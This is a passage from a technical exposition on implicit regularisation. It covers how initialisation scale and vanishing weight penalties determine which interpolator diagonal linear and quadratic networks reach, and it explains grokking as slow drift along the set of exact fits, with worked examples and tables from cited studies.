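where the vector z is a combination of the rows of X. In ordinary linear regression β itself is such a combination. Here the vector with entries arcsinh(βᵢ/(2ω²)) is. This is the optimality condition for minimising, over all interpolators, the convex function

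Q(β) = ω² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/ω²), where q(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x·arcsinh(x/2)

because the derivative of q is arcsinh(x/2). So if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises Q. For small x, q(x) is close to x²/4, so large initial weights lead to the ℓ2 interpolator. For large x it grows like |x| log|x|, and as ω shrinks to zero the solution approaches the ℓ1 interpolator. In the example b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, solving the condition gives these fits:

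| Initial weight ω | Interpolator reached |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

The approach to the ℓ1 solution can be far slower than this. If the input were (1.9, 2) instead of (1, 2), the unwanted coefficient b₁ would shrink only like ω^0.1, so halving it would require initial weights about a thousand times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues prove that exponentially small initial weights are enough to come close to the minimum ℓ1 norm, and that some problems require weights about that small. Very small initial weights also slow training, because they start it near a saddle point of the loss, where all the weights are zero.

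An explicit squared penalty on the weights, as it vanishes, selects the ℓ1 interpolator at the global minimum whatever the value of ω, because the smallest value of aᵢ² + cᵢ² for a given βᵢ is |βᵢ|. If βᵢ is built from D-th powers of the weights instead of squares, with D ≥ 3, training without a penalty still approaches the ℓ1 interpolator as ω shrinks, and ω no longer has to be exponentially small. The vanishing squared penalty, however, now selects the interpolator with the smallest Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D). The two procedures can therefore disagree for these deeper networks, even in the limit of tiny initial weights.

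The relative sizes of the initial weights matter as well as their overall scale. The formula for Q also holds with a different ω for each coefficient, and as the weights shrink, each |βᵢ| in Q is multiplied by about log(1/ωᵢ²). *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) therefore recommends small, uniform initial weights to reach the plain ℓ1 solution.

In the version of the network that multiplies an input weight by an output weight, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the sum of the two squared weights controls the transition. A very unequal pair can therefore lead to an ℓ2-like solution even if its product is small. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) proves that, in a continuous-time version of stochastic gradient descent, the randomness acts like a smaller initial weight and brings the solution closer to the ℓ1 interpolator.

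### Quadratic networks without a penalty

Training a wide quadratic network with a vanishing weight penalty minimises the nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues extend their result to matrices only when the data matrices commute, meaning that their order of multiplication does not matter. The data matrices of quadratic networks do not commute, so the evidence for these networks comes mainly from simulations.

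Martin and colleagues trained students with 0.7d hidden units on labels from a teacher with 0.5d hidden units and noise variance 0.5. They used no penalty, drew the initial weights with three different variances, and averaged over 20 runs, each with new data, a new teacher and new initial weights. Below the interpolation threshold, the students fitted the noisy labels exactly, but their test error depended on the initial variance. Above the threshold, the initial variance no longer affected the test error, which matched the calculated λ → 0+ limit. Linear regression shows the same difference between n < d and n > d.

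For noiseless labels and a student at least as wide as the teacher, Martin and colleagues conjecture from many simulations that training without a penalty recovers the teacher once n/d² exceeds the smaller of two numbers. One is the interpolation threshold. The other is

m/d − (m/d)²/2

for a student with m ≤ d hidden units, which is the number of free parameters in the student's matrix divided by d². The table evaluates their formulas for a teacher with 0.5d hidden units.

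| Student width m | Recovery without a penalty (conjectured) | Recovery as λ → 0+ | Interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.55d | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.408 |
| 0.6d | 0.420 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| 0.7d | 0.437 | 0.422 | 0.437 |
| d | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.438 |

A student slightly wider than the teacher needs fewer samples without a penalty than in the λ → 0+ limit, but the difference is less than 2%, which would be hard to detect in a simulation of moderate size. Wide students need fewer samples with the vanishing penalty, and the difference is largest when the teacher is narrow. With a teacher of 0.2d hidden units and a student of width d, training without a penalty would need n/d² = 0.34 instead of 0.256, about a third more samples.

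The conjectured formula does not contain the initial variance. It presumably applies to initial weights of a fixed size, because their size can affect the solution. In matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries, Woodworth and colleagues found that training from small enough initial weights nearly minimises the nuclear norm and recovers the matrix.

### Fitting first and shrinking later

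With a tiny penalty, training passes close to the unpenalised solution before it moves on to the penalised one. Take the start (4, −2) in the example b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 again, now with λ = 0.001. By time 0.5 the coefficients are close to (5, 0) and the training error is almost zero. They then follow

(1 + 4e^(−2λt), 2 − 2e^(−2λt))

along the line of exact fits towards (1, 2), at the slow rate calculated earlier for null components. Meanwhile the prediction for the new input (1, 0) falls from 5 to about 1, with almost no change in the training error.

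If the true coefficients are (1, 2), this is a small case of grokking, in which the test error falls long after the training error does. Researchers first used the term for networks trained on modular arithmetic. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a linear model learns to add three numbers from the single sample 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The model first reaches the plane of exact fits and then moves straight to (1, 1, 1).

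Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that general smooth losses produce the same two phases. Over any fixed length of time, the penalised path converges to the unpenalised path as λ → 0. Over times of order 1/λ, it moves along the set of minimisers in the direction that reduces the ℓ2 norm fastest. Taking λ to zero first therefore gives the unpenalised solution, whereas taking t to infinity first gives the point where the slow drift ends.

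The proof assumes that the unpenalised path stays bounded and that the minimisers near its endpoint form a smooth surface, with the loss rising at least quadratically away from it. These assumptions exclude separable classification, where the weights grow without bound, and ReLU networks, although the paper's experiments show similar behaviour in a small ReLU network. On a curved surface, the drift may end at a local minimum of the norm instead of the minimum-norm interpolator.

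In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues reconstructed a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, using a product of two trained matrices. With a penalty strength of 0.001, the training loss was close to zero by about time 1. The test error began to fall at around time 100, and by time 10,000 all but three singular values had decayed and the product matched the true matrix.

The drift lowers the norm but doesn't necessarily improve predictions. If the true coefficients in the two-coefficient example were (5, 0), moving to (1, 2) would raise the excess risk from 0 to 20 for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. Kur and colleagues tested how the match between norm and signal affects late improvement in diagonal networks. They found larger gains near interpolation when the implicit penalty was closer to ℓ1 and the signal was sparser.

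Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that ridge regression can fit the training data early but have a high test error for a long time before that error falls. Their theorem covers noiseless labels, random initial coefficients and more features than samples. The bound on the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on the penalty once λ is small, whereas the guaranteed wait for a low test error is proportional to 1/λ. Larger initial coefficients lengthen both times, but only logarithmically.

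Their default experiment has 100 samples, 1,000 features and a penalty that shrinks the null component by 0.01% per step. With these values, the bounds imply a training error below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and a test error above 0.01 for at least 12,000. However, the inputs and true coefficients are so small that always predicting zero would have a test error of only 0.001. The late improvement therefore comes from the decay of the random initial weights, and is little evidence of learning the signal.

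Xu and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. In linear regression, the fitted noise lies in the row space, while the slow drift changes only the null-space component. When λ is tiny, training longer therefore removes the effect of the starting point but not the amplified noise.
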